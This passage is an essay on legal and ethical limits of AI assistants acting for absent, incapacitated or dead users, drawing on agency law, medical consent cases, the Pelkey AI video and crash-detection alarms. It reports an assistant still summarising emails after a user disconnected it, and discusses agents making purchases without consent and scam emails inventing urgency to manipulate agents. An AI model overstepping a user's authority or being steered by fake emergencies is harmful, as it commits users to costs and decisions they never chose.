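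In the same paper, Brunet suggests something more useful for an assistant, a *delegate*, which is a partial copy with a limited task and lifespan that hands over a short record when it ends. If Hanna's shopping agent worked like that, it would expire after a year or two, list the rules it had been following and ask which ones she wanted to keep. If she could no longer answer, a person who knew her would have to look at the list, which is better than software following the rules for another decade without anyone reading them.

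### When an agent's authority used to end

For centuries, English and American law ended an agent's authority when the principal could no longer make decisions. Judges reasoned that an agent exercises the principal's own power, so a principal who has lost the power to act can't act through someone else. Such a principal also couldn't supervise or dismiss the agent.

This rule defeated one of the main reasons for appointing an agent. An elderly widow who feared becoming confused might sign a *power of attorney*, a document letting her daughter manage her money. Once she became confused, the document lapsed. The daughter then had to ask a court to appoint a guardian, which was slow, expensive and often humiliating for the mother.

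The law could also be hard on agents. In the English case *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors went on defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane. The court made them pay the other side's wasted costs because, by acting for him, they had implied that they still had his authority. The law sometimes protected people who dealt with an agent. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man who had let his wife buy on his credit became insane, and she kept buying from a tradesman who didn't know about the illness. After the husband recovered, the court held that he had to pay.

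Legislatures eventually let people grant a *durable power of attorney*, which continues after the principal loses capacity. Virginia passed a statute in the 1950s, a model law of 1969 spread the idea, and every American state now recognises such powers. England followed in 1985. At first, the document generally had to state that the power would survive incapacity. An American model act of 2006 reversed that default, so in states that have adopted it, a power is durable unless the document states otherwise.

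All of these laws set conditions for letting an agent carry on. The principal signs a document naming an agent, who owes her loyalty and may have to account to a court for her money. Under the 2006 model act, the agent can't make gifts or change who inherits the principal's pension unless the document expressly allows it. The principal gives up her chance to supervise the agent later, but she has chosen who will act, and other people can check the agent's work.

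Software that keeps running has the same durability but lacks those protections. Claude's scheduled tasks can run while all of a user's devices are switched off, and a subscription can keep charging a bank account for years. A user may stop understanding what her assistant does without anyone noticing. She never decided that it should continue after she lost capacity, and the assistant can't hold a power of attorney because the holder must be a person who can owe duties.

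The modern American rule on notice also fits software poorly. Under the Restatement, an ordinary agent keeps its authority after the principal loses capacity, until it has notice either that she will not recover or that a court has declared her incapable. An assistant that reads Hanna's email might see appointments at a memory clinic and the same question sent to her sister four times in a week. If it treats these as notice and stops acting, it may cut off a competent woman who is arranging care for her mother. If it ignores them, it may keep making commitments for someone who can't understand them. Most people would also dislike an assistant that diagnoses them.

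It would be better for Hanna to settle this while she is well. She could give her sister a durable power of attorney and tell the assistant to take instructions from her sister once doctors confirm that Hanna has lost capacity. The electricity bill should still get paid, and her sister would be answerable for it. The assistant should stop replying to invitations as Hanna. If Tom writes, her sister can answer him, or the assistant can tell him under its own name whom to contact. If Hanna has made no arrangement, the assistant could ask her every few months whether she wants its standing tasks to continue, and suspend those that commit her to anything new if she doesn't answer.

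### What Claire Vo disconnected

An agent may go on acting after a person who is still competent withdraws consent. Claire Vo, the founder of another AI product, reported that the assistant Instinct summarised her emails three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account in August 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page, the connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of her messages for later searches. The newest stored email dated from before she disconnected, and nobody has confirmed that Instinct still had access to her Gmail account.

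The disconnection may have worked as its engineers intended, by stopping new mail from reaching Instinct. A user who turns off access might want only that, or might also want the assistant to stop using the mail it already has, or to delete it. Someone changing email providers may want to keep old messages searchable, while someone who no longer trusts the product wants them deleted. If the scope of consent depends on the evidence about what a person means, as Dougherty argues, so does the scope of a withdrawal, and turning off the connection is fairly good evidence that the user doesn't want the assistant to keep reading her mail aloud to her.

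Spear Street, Instinct's maker, could have resolved the doubt by asking Vo, when she pressed the button, whether to delete the stored copies. Until she answered, the safer reading was that she wanted them left alone. A user can undo an unwanted pause in searching with a few clicks, but a summary she didn't want shows her that a company still holds letters she thought she had taken back.

Withdrawing consent affects only what happens afterwards, even when a company honours the withdrawal fully. European data protection law requires companies that rely on consent to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. If Hanna revokes her assistant's permission to accept invitations, that doesn't cancel the dinner it accepted yesterday. Tom may keep relying on the assistant's messages until he learns that it no longer acts for her. Those messages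 may bind her through apparent authority, so she has to tell him as well as revoke the permission.

### Agents that never hear about it

Telling everyone that permission has been withdrawn is harder when one agent has passed work to another. Suppose Hanna asks her assistant to plan a weekend in Lisbon. It sends her dates and passport details to a travel company's agent, which asks a hotel broker's agent to hold a room. That evening she decides not to go and withdraws her permission. Her assistant stops at once, but the travel company's agent has its own copy of her details and its own account with the broker, and it keeps both even if she turns her assistant off. The broker's agent may have no record that the booking needed Hanna's consent. The room stays reserved, and a deposit falls due on Friday.

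Jenkins and colleagues explain why such chains are hard to follow. Different companies may supply an agent's underlying model, its plugins, its memory and the smaller agents it hands parts of a task to. One instruction can set off a long series of dependent actions, each harder to trace than the one before, and the records of an earlier step may belong to another company. To withdraw consent throughout the chain, someone needs to identify every agent in it, including the last.

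A complete record of the chain would supply that, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that the records making agents accountable can also become a form of surveillance. A list of every company that has handled Hanna's passport details, with times and purposes, would let her withdraw them, but anyone who obtained the list could learn a good deal about her life. European law takes a middle course by requiring a company that erases a person's data to tell those it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In a long chain of agents, companies will be tempted to use that exception often.

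Short-lived permissions would help. If each permission lasted an hour and an agent could renew it only through the agent above it, Hanna could stop the whole chain by not renewing the first, without anyone having to find the broker. This would not retrieve copies of her passport details, so her assistant should send as few of those details as possible. The broker needed her dates but didn't need her passport until she arrived.

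### The statement of Christopher Pelkey

Death ends even a durable power of attorney. An executor then deals with the dead person's property, but has no authority to speak as that person. Hanna's assistant, if left running, could accept Tom's next invitation a week after her funeral. It could also make new statements in her name, as one American family deliberately did for a dead man.

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, during a road rage confrontation at a traffic light in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister Stacey Wales played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother addressed the court.

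Wales wrote the script for the video. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*, reports that she had struggled with her own statement because she had not forgiven Horcasitas and didn't want to pretend she had, but she felt certain that her brother would have forgiven him. Her husband and his business partner made the video in a few days from four and a half minutes of footage and Pelkey's funeral photograph. They trimmed his beard, removed the sunglasses from his hat and added a laugh. The likeness first said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It then told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and went on, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

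The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." The ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that he called the video genuine and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. Kim reports that Lang also told the relatives that they had demanded the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey "speak from his heart, as you saw it". Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, although prosecutors had asked for nine.

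Horcasitas appealed, although his lawyer had not objected to the video at the hearing. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing (Bontke, 2026, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*). The judges wrote that the video depicted Pelkey's thoughts as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). They had no doubt that the video had played some role in the sentence, and found that this made the hearing fundamentally unfair. By 30 October prosecutors were appealing to the state's Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026).

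The video's plea for forgiveness may, oddly, have led to a longer sentence. The judge may have found Pelkey so likeable that his death seemed worse, or he might have given the same sentence without the video. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes Wales as saying that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Wales had meant it to sway him, and saw nothing wrong in trying to show a stranger who her brother was.

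Wales also told Gault that she would read the same words herself at a new hearing. The difference matters because if she said "Chris would have forgiven you", the judge would hear a claim about her brother from someone who loved him, and could wonder how she knew. In the video, nobody appears to be making a claim. Judge Lang's words "as you saw it" show that he knew the family was behind the statement, but he had just described Pelkey's forgiveness as a fact. Forgiving, like apologising, depends on the state of mind of the person who does it. Pelkey was dead and could not forgive Horcasitas, and a script by someone who had not forgiven Horcasitas could not do it on Pelkey's behalf.

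Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the likeness was labelled as AI but also called itself a true representation of who Pelkey was, and that the judges thought no disclaimer could cure that error. They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its article quotes the ruling at length.

The recipients here, a judge and a man facing prison, both needed to know whose views they were hearing. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer argued that he had no real chance to rebut the statement. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*, Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, said the statement's gentle tone contrasted starkly with witnesses' accounts of Pelkey getting out of his car and challenging Horcasitas to a fight. Lamm was speaking for his client, and Pelkey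 may have believed in forgiveness even if he lost his temper at a traffic light, but the video showed the judge only his forgiving side.

### Whether a false voice can harm the dead

Wales wanted to honour her brother, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Kim that sincere statements like hers were probably the least objectionable kind of false AI video. If a relative with a grudge had instead made Pelkey's likeness demand revenge, contrary to his beliefs, Horcasitas and the family would both have a complaint. Philosophers have long debated whether Pelkey, being dead, would have one too.

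Epicurus thought that death can't harm us, because it comes only when we no longer exist. By the same reasoning, a false video made after Pelkey's death seems unable to harm him, because he no longer exists to see it or suffer from it.

The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg answered in 1984 that the victim is the person who was once alive. People have interests in things beyond their own experience, such as what becomes of their children and what others believe about them. If an event after a man's death defeats one of these interests, it harms the living man who had it, even though he never finds out. Pitcher argued that later events can make something true of an earlier person without causing any change in him, so a video made in 2025 could harm someone as he was in 2021 without altering the past. He wrote that if the world ended during the next presidency, it would already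 be true of Ronald Reagan, then in office, that he was the second-to-last president.

Sceptics think that we confuse dead people with our memories of them, and that concern for the living explains all that needs explaining. Lies about the dead upset survivors, and living people would worry if they expected others to lie about them later. But if a man with no family or friends asks a nurse to burn his diary unread after his death, and she publishes it with his name changed, hardly anyone alive need be hurt or alarmed. Most people would still think that she had wronged the man himself. Concern for the living accounts for a good deal, but it explains this judgement poorly, whereas Pitcher and Feinberg can explain it.

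On their view, a false voice matters to the dead because of what they cared about in life, so it belongs mainly with the idea of living by one's own values. After death, sovereignty protects only the decisions the person actually made, such as a will or an instruction to burn a diary. Pelkey left no known decision about AI likenesses for the video to override. If Wales was right about him, the video also fitted his values. According to Bot Mutiny, the state told the appeal court that the video was consistent with a statement Pelkey had written himself, which his brother read at the hearing. That is some evidence that Wales was right, and reading Pelkey's own statement was also a better way to let the judge hear from him.

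### Who may consent for the dead

The consent condition in Danaher and Nyholm's principle for digital duplicates gives no clear answer when a person has died without mentioning duplicates, because a relative's permission is not the dead person's consent, just as a surrogate's decision is not the patient's own. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether next of kin may consent instead, and what should happen if those relatives use a duplicate to promote a political cause that the dead person opposed.

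Several American states treat a dead person's likeness largely as property. California, for example, lets heirs control its commercial use for 70 years. That stops strangers from selling a dead singer's likeness, but an heir can license it for uses the singer would have hated. Family members also disagree with one another and have their own interests. Wales wanted a long sentence, and a likeness of her brother was powerful material for one side to present at the hearing, however honestly she wrote what it said.

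Relatives have a stronger claim to refuse a use of a dead person's likeness than to approve one. If Pelkey's family had objected to a television company's reconstruction of him, their refusal would have stopped strangers from attributing invented words to him and done the company little harm. Their approval also has some value, because they knew him and would notice an inaccurate portrayal, but they can only give permission to portray him as they remember him. That permission works best when the portrayal is clearly the family's own, so a video for relatives at a memorial needs much less justification than one for a judge deciding a prison sentence.

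People can give full consent only while they are alive. The actor Robin Williams restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death. In a Shoah Foundation project described by Kozlovski and Makhortykh, Holocaust survivors recorded answers to a great many questions. Visitors ask questions in their own words, and software chooses the closest recorded answer to play. Pinchas Gutter, one of the survivors, agreed to take part and said everything that visitors hear from him. When no recording fits a question, the visitor gets no good answer.

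Making her brother's video led Wales to think about her own death. Kim reports that Wales went into her closet one evening and recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needed clear audio of her voice. The recording includes no instructions about how they may use it. She could add a minute saying whom she trusts with her voice and what she would never want it used to say, which nobody had thought to ask her brother.

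## Spoiling tomatoes and other urgent acts for an absent owner

Nobody could ask Christopher Pelkey what he wanted to tell the court, but the staff of a British railway company could have asked a customer before selling the customer's tomatoes. LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* describes how the Great Western Railway agreed to carry the tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London, by ship to Weymouth and then by train. Bad weather held up the ship for three days, and a strike then delayed the unloading. By then some of the tomatoes were going bad, so the staff sold the load locally without asking the customer.

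The owner sued. *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920), in Lloyd's Law Reports, lists the issue before the Court of Appeal as carriers' right to sell delayed perishable goods. The judges held the company liable because its staff could have contacted the owner once the ship had docked. The owner might then have sent a lorry, found a buyer nearby or told them to go ahead with the sale.

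The company had relied on *agency of necessity*. Under this doctrine, someone looking after another person's property may act for the owner without permission when events force a decision, and the act can bind the owner. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, explains that agency is otherwise based on consent, and that judges stepped in to help a growing commercial community. A law textbook from Thomson Reuters gives four conditions:

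1. The owner has entrusted the property to the person who acts.
2. The action or expense is commercially necessary.
3. Contacting the owner is impossible or extraordinarily difficult.
4. The person acts in good faith and in the owner's interest.

In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924), a fur dealer in Bucharest had bought skins from London merchants, but the First World War made him unreachable before they could send them. The merchants sold the skins to other people, and the dealer asked for his goods after the war. The judge found no necessity because furs keep well in storage, these were rising in value, and their owner was willing to wait. The judge also did not believe that the merchants had acted in good faith. He was open to the doctrine itself, and Vollans quotes him as saying that the common law must meet "sets of fact abnormal as well as usual".

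In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), Swaffield's horse arrived at Sandy station late at night, and the railway company lodged it at a livery stable. He did not collect it the next morning and refused to give instructions unless the company took full responsibility for storing and delivering it. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and sued him for the stable bill, which the court made him pay. Thomson Reuters uses the case to illustrate the four conditions, but it fits the third badly, because the company knew where Swaffield was and had been arguing with him for months. The horse needed feeding while he refused to decide. Britain's highest court reached a similar result in 1981, in a case where a cargo owner knew that salvors had rescued its wheat but gave no instructions for storing it.

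### A neighbour and a burst pipe

Legal systems descended from Roman law have a broader doctrine, *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate. It covers strangers as well as people who already hold the owner's property. In a House of Lords (1989) case about medical treatment, Lord Goff noted that the Roman version was meant for householders who were away for a long time.

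Germany's version is in sections 677 to 687 of its Civil Code. Suppose Hanna is abroad and her neighbour sees water running out under her front door. The main rules would apply as follows.

| Section | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 677 | The helper must do what the owner's interests require, taking account of her real or presumed will | He stops the leak but does not choose her a new kitchen |
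| 678 | A helper who should have realised that she would not want his help pays for any damage, even if he was careful | She had told him never to enter her flat |
| 679 | Her objection does not count if a duty in the public interest, or a legal duty to support someone, would otherwise go unmet | He secures loose roof tiles above a public pavement |
| 680 | A helper averting imminent danger is liable only for intent and gross negligence | He scratches the floor while rushing to the stopcock |
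| 681 | He must tell her as soon as he reasonably can, and wait for her decision unless delay is dangerous | He turns off the water, then rings her before ordering repairs |
| 683 | He can recover his expenses if helping fitted her interests and her real or presumed will | She repays the emergency plumber's fee |
| 684 | Otherwise she returns only what she gained, unless she ratifies what he did | He had her hall repainted as well |
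| 687 | She can claim against someone who knowingly treats her affairs as his own | He rents out her flat and keeps the money |

The other three sections deal with helpers who lack legal capacity, help meant as a gift, and mistakes about whose affairs they are.

An older English version of the German Civil Code's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* has "real or presumed will", while the current translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice has "real or putative intent". Under either wording, hypothetical consent helps to determine what the neighbour may do and whether he gets his money back, but he must still ask Hanna before he does anything that can safely wait.

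Section 692 of the code makes this plainer for people who store goods for someone else. They may change the agreed way of storing the goods if they can assume that the owner would approve, but they must first tell her and wait for her answer, unless waiting is dangerous.

German law ordinarily doesn't let the neighbour sign a contract in Hanna's name, so he hires the plumber in his own name, pays, and then asks her to reimburse him. This gives him a reason to consider whether she would want the expense. An AI agent usually pays with the user's card, so if it misjudges what the user wants, the user has to try to get the money back.

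### What a surgeon may do before the patient wakes

In *Negotiorum Gestio*, Lytvynenko analyses the emergency exception in medicine as a form of the Roman doctrine of the same name. The cases include patients under anaesthetic whose surgeons found an unexpected problem. Two Canadian judgments set the usual limit on the exception.

In *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a badly diseased testicle and removed it. The patient sued him for assault and lost. The court considered immediate removal necessary to preserve the man's life and prevent serious harm, according to Wheeler's article for hospital staff, *The ear, the tube, and the testis. Operating without consent*.

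Ruchi, in *Murray v McMurchy*, describes a 1949 case that had the opposite outcome. During a Caesarean section, a doctor found fibroid tumours in his patient's womb. He thought another pregnancy might be dangerous, so he tied her fallopian tubes. The court awarded her $3,000 because the fibroids had put her in no immediate danger and the general consent form her husband had signed did not cover sterilisation. The judge declined to add punitive damages because the doctor had meant well.

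Mondaq's *Consent and Informed Consent A Note* distinguishes necessary procedures from those that are "merely convenient". "Convenient" is a little unfair to the doctor in *Murray*. Sterilising the patient later would have meant a second operation, with another anaesthetic and more pain, and sparing her that is a medical reason. But she should have been the one to weigh a second operation against the chance of another child. She could not become pregnant again before she woke up, so waiting to ask her would not have exposed her to the danger he feared.

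*Marshall* is harder to judge from outside. If the surgeon could safely have left the testicle in place for two days, the patient could have decided for himself. The court had to rely heavily on medical opinion about whether waiting was safe, and the surgeon who claimed urgency would be excused if the court agreed.

American courts had divided over the same problem. In 1905 a Minnesota court awarded damages to a Mrs Mohr, who had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The court found no emergency. In 1912 a New Jersey court, whose judgment CounselStack reproduces, decided that anaesthesia had changed how the old rule applied, and treated the surgeon as the unconscious patient's representative. That approach gives surgeons great power over people who are about to wake up. Wheeler, whose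 view is closer to the Minnesota decision, advises fellow surgeons to leave alone anything they find that can safely wait for another day and another anaesthetic.

Even a real medical need does not override a refusal. PastPaperHero's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* describes a 1935 Canadian case in which a man with a badly injured hand twice told the surgeon not to amputate it. The surgeon said he would act on what he found, and he removed the hand to prevent blood poisoning. Two other doctors agreed that the amputation was medically necessary, but the surgeon lost his fee and had to pay $50 in damages.

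In 1989 Lord Goff brought the merchants' and doctors' cases under one principle. There must be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person being helped, and the action must be what a reasonable person would do in their best interests. He ruled out intervening when someone more suitable is available and willing to act, or against the person's known wishes. If an unconscious patient will soon wake, the surgeon should do no more than is reasonably required before then.

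Lord Goff also said that the principle was "one of necessity, not of emergency", which made it much wider. The case before him concerned F, a 36-year-old woman who could not consent to sterilisation because of a mental disability. The operation was not urgent, but she would not be able to consent later either, and the court ruled that it could go ahead. Lord Goff acknowledged a fear in the United States that carers might have patients sterilised for administrative convenience. He therefore wanted doctors to get a court's opinion first, and his colleague Lord Griffiths would have made the court's approval compulsory. An independent check like this is a poor substitute for the woman's own decision, but there is no good reason to skip it when nothing is urgent.

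### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that is known to be unsafe. Mill says that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks people should warn him and then let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think.

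Mill's reason for stopping the man is a prediction about what he wants. The lack of time is another reason to stop him, because holding him for a few seconds makes it possible to tell him about the bridge. If he already knows about the bridge and is crossing because his daughter is trapped on the far side, the prediction was wrong, but it was still reasonable to hold him long enough to ask. Once he has answered, the second reason no longer applies. Mill's rule about mere risk suggests that whoever is holding him should then let go if he has a fair chance of getting across.

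Urgency is therefore a better reason to stop someone long enough to ask them than to decide for them. An absent person can't be stopped and asked, so the equivalent is to keep her options open until she can choose. Stabling Swaffield's horse did this, and the London merchants would have done the same by storing the furs. Tying a woman's fallopian tubes took a choice away from her. Sometimes nothing can keep the decision open. Tomatoes rot if nobody sells them, and a surgeon who believes that a patient will die before he can wake her has to choose. Someone acting for an absent person needs to predict what she would want only in cases like these.

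Pausing to check with the person can also decide the matter. If Hanna is bidding in an online auction and her assistant blocks the bid for ten minutes to ask whether she is sure, she may lose the painting. Mill's bystander was preventing a death, and the man lost almost nothing by the delay. To justify blocking Hanna's bid, the assistant would need better evidence of a mistake than a high price.

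### A flight cancelled at one in the morning

Hanna is asleep. She is due to fly to Dublin at seven in the morning for her cousin's wedding at four that afternoon. At one in the morning, the airline cancels her flight and offers her a free seat on its next one, which lands after the ceremony. Her assistant, which can read her email and pay with her card, finds a nonrefundable €310 ticket on another airline's flight that arrives at noon and has two seats left. Buying the ticket would be within the assistant's scope if Hanna had told it to replace cancelled flights up to that price, but she has never mentioned cancellations.

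Hanna has entrusted the assistant with her bookings, so the merchants' first condition is easy to meet. The third is harder, because a sleeping person can still be reached. The assistant should ring her phone until she wakes. For an optional meeting it might be better to let her sleep, but most people would rather lose an hour's sleep than miss a family wedding. If her phone is off and her sister is booked on the same flight, the assistant could call the sister, who may have a key to Hanna's flat. The sister is also the sort of person Lord Goff had in mind as more suitable to act.

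Suppose nobody answers. Whether the assistant needs to buy the ticket depends on what would happen if it waited until Hanna's alarm at five. If forty seats are left, it should wait, but if only two are left and a planeload of stranded passengers is looking for seats, both will probably be gone by then. One can calculate how likely a loss must be before acting is better than waiting. The assistant should also look for a cheaper option that commits her to less, such as a fare it can hold for a small fee.

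If no such option exists, buying the ticket is defensible, unless the assistant knows that she has very little money or doesn't want to go. She can still stay at home, so the purchase keeps her choice open at a cost of €310. If she wrote to a friend last week that she was dreading the wedding and hoping for snow, the assistant has less reason to assume that she would want to pay. The assistant fails the good-faith condition if it picks this ticket because the assistant's maker earns a commission on it. The London merchants similarly stood to gain from deciding that their customer's furs needed to be sold.

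The purchase does not justify everything that might go with it. The assistant should not accept a refund for the old flight, because under European rules Hanna would normally lose her right to have the airline get her to Dublin. Extending her hotel stay and booking a car can wait until she is awake. The assistant has no reason to apologise to her cousin in her name for the trouble. Like the sterilisation in *Murray*, these are sensible things to do while one is there anyway, but the person concerned can decide about them in a few hours. The assistant should leave a message as the first thing on her screen at five, telling her what it bought, what it cost and why it did not wait.

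### When the agent can nearly always send a message

Lord Goff remarked that modern communications had overcome the difficulty of reaching distant owners, which once let ships' masters act for them. An AI agent can message its user in a second, so on a strict reading it could almost never claim necessity. But if Hanna doesn't see the message, she will lose the seat just as she would if the assistant couldn't contact her. The better condition is that the agent asked in a way likely to reach her and had no answer by the last moment when acting could help. It should word the question so she can answer half asleep: "Your 7:00 flight is cancelled. Another gets you there by noon for €310, no refund. Shall I buy it?"

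If she doesn't reply, her silence isn't consent. The assistant may still buy the ticket, but the justification is that she will otherwise lose something she probably cares about.

The duty to ask also starts earlier for an agent that watches its user's affairs all day. If a storm warning for the morning appeared at eight in the evening, while Hanna was reading on the sofa, the assistant should have asked her then what to do if the airline cancelled. If it stayed silent until one in the morning, it helped create the emergency. Similarly, someone at the Great Western could have contacted the owner of the tomatoes during the days of bad weather or the strike that followed.

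An agent's maker can ask for permission even earlier, when the user sets the agent up. Airlines cancel flights every day, so the maker of a travel assistant can ask each user at setup whether it may rebook her at night and how much it may spend. Her answer would be a standing permission, so the assistant would not need to rely on necessity. Necessity would then cover only events that neither the maker nor the user could reasonably have planned for.

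This also weakens any claim that the maker should benefit from the milder liability in section 680. The rule protects a neighbour who has to act in a panic, and who might hesitate to help if every slip could cost them money. In 2019 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply it to sports teachers after a pupil collapsed in class, because first aid was part of their job. A company that sells an assistant to deal with travel problems is more like the teachers than the neighbour. The company could answer that, under full liability, it would build assistants that do nothing while the last seats sell out. That is a reason to limit its liability for a sensible purchase that turns out badly, but not to excuse it for failing to ring the user first.

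### Deadlines that somebody chose

While the assistant is comparing fares, a website shows a countdown that reads "This price expires in 9:59." The seller set this deadline and can extend it. If it passes, Hanna loses only the chance to pay that price. The tomatoes, by contrast, would have rotted whatever anyone wanted, and their owner would have lost something they already had.

European consumer law treats some of these countdowns as unfair. It forbids traders to claim falsely that a product will be available only for a very short time in order to get an immediate decision and deprive the customer of time to make an informed choice. An agent that treats the countdown as an emergency gives the seller that result, and the customer never sees the pressure. Honest sellers have deadlines too, because they can't hold stock for ever, but a true deadline is only a reason to ask Hanna quickly, since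 all she misses if she can't answer is a bargain.

Missing a deadline that people set can cause a serious loss. A court may throw out a claim that arrives a day late, and an employer may withdraw a job offer at midnight. An agent that can't reach its user could ask the court for more time, which preserves her claim without deciding how to argue it. It could also ask the employer for another day, under its own name. But it should not accept the job, because the offer may matter more to her than anything else in her inbox, and that makes it more important that she answers herself.

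A scammer goes further and invents the emergency. Suppose Hanna receives a second email at ten past one: "Your flight is cancelled. To keep your place on the replacement, confirm your card details within 20 minutes." Her flight really has been cancelled, so the message looks plausible. People who know this trick still fall for it, so the US Federal Trade Commission tells consumers to treat pressure to act immediately as a sign of fraud.

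The problem is worse for software whose powers expand in an emergency, because anyone who can persuade it that there is an emergency can give it powers its user never granted. The agent should therefore confirm the facts through a source the sender does not control, such as the airline's own website. It should not pay an unfamiliar recipient or give away a password because a sender claims that time is short. This rule will occasionally work against a user, as when a real friend, stranded abroad with a borrowed phone, writes to ask for money. The agent can ring the friend's usual number and keep trying to wake its user, but it should not send the money itself.

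## Crash alarms that call for help unless stopped

Some phones call the emergency services after a car crash unless their owner stops the call in time. One evening in June 2025, Natalia Sidorska lost control of her car on the Horseshoe Pass in Wales, and it rolled 330 feet down the mountainside into a field. Her iPhone's crash alert saved her, according to Highways News' *One life saved, one wasted call-out*. The same article describes Derbyshire police responding to an alert that turned out to come from a mobility scooter on a bumpy field.

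These phones use a *veto window*, a delay in which a person can stop an announced act. If the person stays silent, the act goes ahead. Hanna's silence was not consent when she slept through her assistant's calls about the cancelled flight. A crash alarm also gets no consent from a silent person, but it calls for help anyway, and most people are glad that it does.

### How phones and cars make the call

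Apple describes a process with five steps:

1. The phone's sensors register something typical of a severe crash, such as a sudden change of speed and a loud noise.
2. For ten seconds the phone sounds an alarm, shows an alert and reads it aloud. The owner can call for help or dismiss the alert.
3. If she does neither, a 30-second countdown begins. The phone makes loud whoops, vibrates hard and flashes its light.
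4. The phone then calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message saying that it has detected a severe crash and that its owner is unresponsive. The message gives her coordinates and repeats every five seconds, more quietly after the first time so that anyone nearby can talk over it.
5. If she has listed emergency contacts, the phone texts them her location and tells them about the crash.

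The owner of a Google Pixel phone has 60 seconds to say "Cancel" or tap "I'm OK", according to Google's *Get help in an emergency using your Pixel phone*.

After a severe crash, usually one that sets off an airbag, the European Union's built-in eCall system makes the car call 112, the European emergency number. The car opens a voice line and sends up to 140 bytes of data, including the vehicle's identity, its last three locations and the number of fastened seat belts. Occupants get no time to cancel the call before it is made. iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems* lists official tests for eCall equipment, including a check that people in the car can't end the call themselves, so an unhurt driver can only tell the operator that she is fine.

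| | iPhone | Pixel | eCall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns it on | Apple, by default | The owner | The carmaker, because the law requires it |
| Time to stop the call | 40 seconds | 60 seconds | None |
| What the operator gets | Recorded message, location, open line | Recorded message, location, open line | Open line, location, data about the car |

A Pixel owner who turns on crash detection agrees in advance that her phone may call for help if she doesn't respond. Google's Safety Check is an even clearer example of advance consent. Someone walking home alone can set it for 45 minutes. If she doesn't respond within 60 seconds of the time running out, her phone shares her location with people she has chosen.

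An iPhone owner who has never noticed the crash detection setting has not arranged for her phone to call for help. The justification for calling anyway is that nobody can ask her, she may be dying, and nearly everyone in her position would want an ambulance. Drivers have even less say over eCall, because lawmakers decided for them. But a crashed car may also contain passengers and block a road, so the driver's wishes are not the only ones that matter.

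### Who pays for the false alarms

According to the European Emergency Number Association's *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025), emergency centres in 15 countries received 356,746 eCalls in 2024, of which only 53,682, about 15%, concerned real emergencies. All 18 of Malta's eCalls were real, while 98.3% of Portugal's 15,626 were false alarms.

Many of these calls came from occupants pressing an SOS button, not from a car misjudging a crash. In the UK, over 85% of eCalls in 2024 began that way. *Spoiler Alert* (Reed, 2025) classes about three-quarters of the manual calls and a third of the automatic ones as false, because operators did not connect them to an emergency service. Combined, two-thirds were false (RAC Foundation, *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms*, 2025). In Finland, about 80% of all eCalls and 94% of manual ones were false, according to Traficom, the country's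 transport agency. People press the button by mistake, children play with it, and car dealers demonstrate it. Some Vauxhall and Peugeot models require drivers to press it together with another button to change their privacy settings.

The phones had a different problem, false alarms, which became obvious in their first winter. Dispatchers in the skiing area of Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January (The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*). A fire department in Nagano, Japan, counted 134 false alarms in under six weeks, mostly from skiers, according to PhoneArena's *iPhones crash detection feature is trolling the Japanese emergency services*. In Cook County, Minnesota, the only dispatcher on duty also looks after the jail's inmates. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software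 triggers fake 911 calls* quotes an official's estimate that false calls had taken nearly 30 hours of staff time.

Apple released an update in November 2022 with unspecified "Crash Detection optimizations", but the false calls continued, MacRumors (2022) reported. Apple later told Entrepreneur that further updates had reduced them and that it had given call centres training materials. It also gave owners more time to stop a call. In early 2023 they had 20 seconds in total, according to MacRumors (2023). The final countdown was 10 seconds in an older version of Apple's instructions and is now 30. The change gives an unhurt skier longer to find her phone but delays the call for a crash victim by 20 seconds.

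Google's engineers focused on severe crashes, which they found were more common at 25 miles per hour or above (Google's *Car Crash Detection on Pixel*). Raising the trigger threshold reduces false alarms, but the phone will then miss some people badly hurt at lower speeds.

Emergency services adapted too. Summit County followed up every alert and sent ski patrol when the owner didn't answer. Dispatchers in neighbouring Grand County often screened the calls and rang back only if they had another sign of trouble, according to The Colorado Sun.

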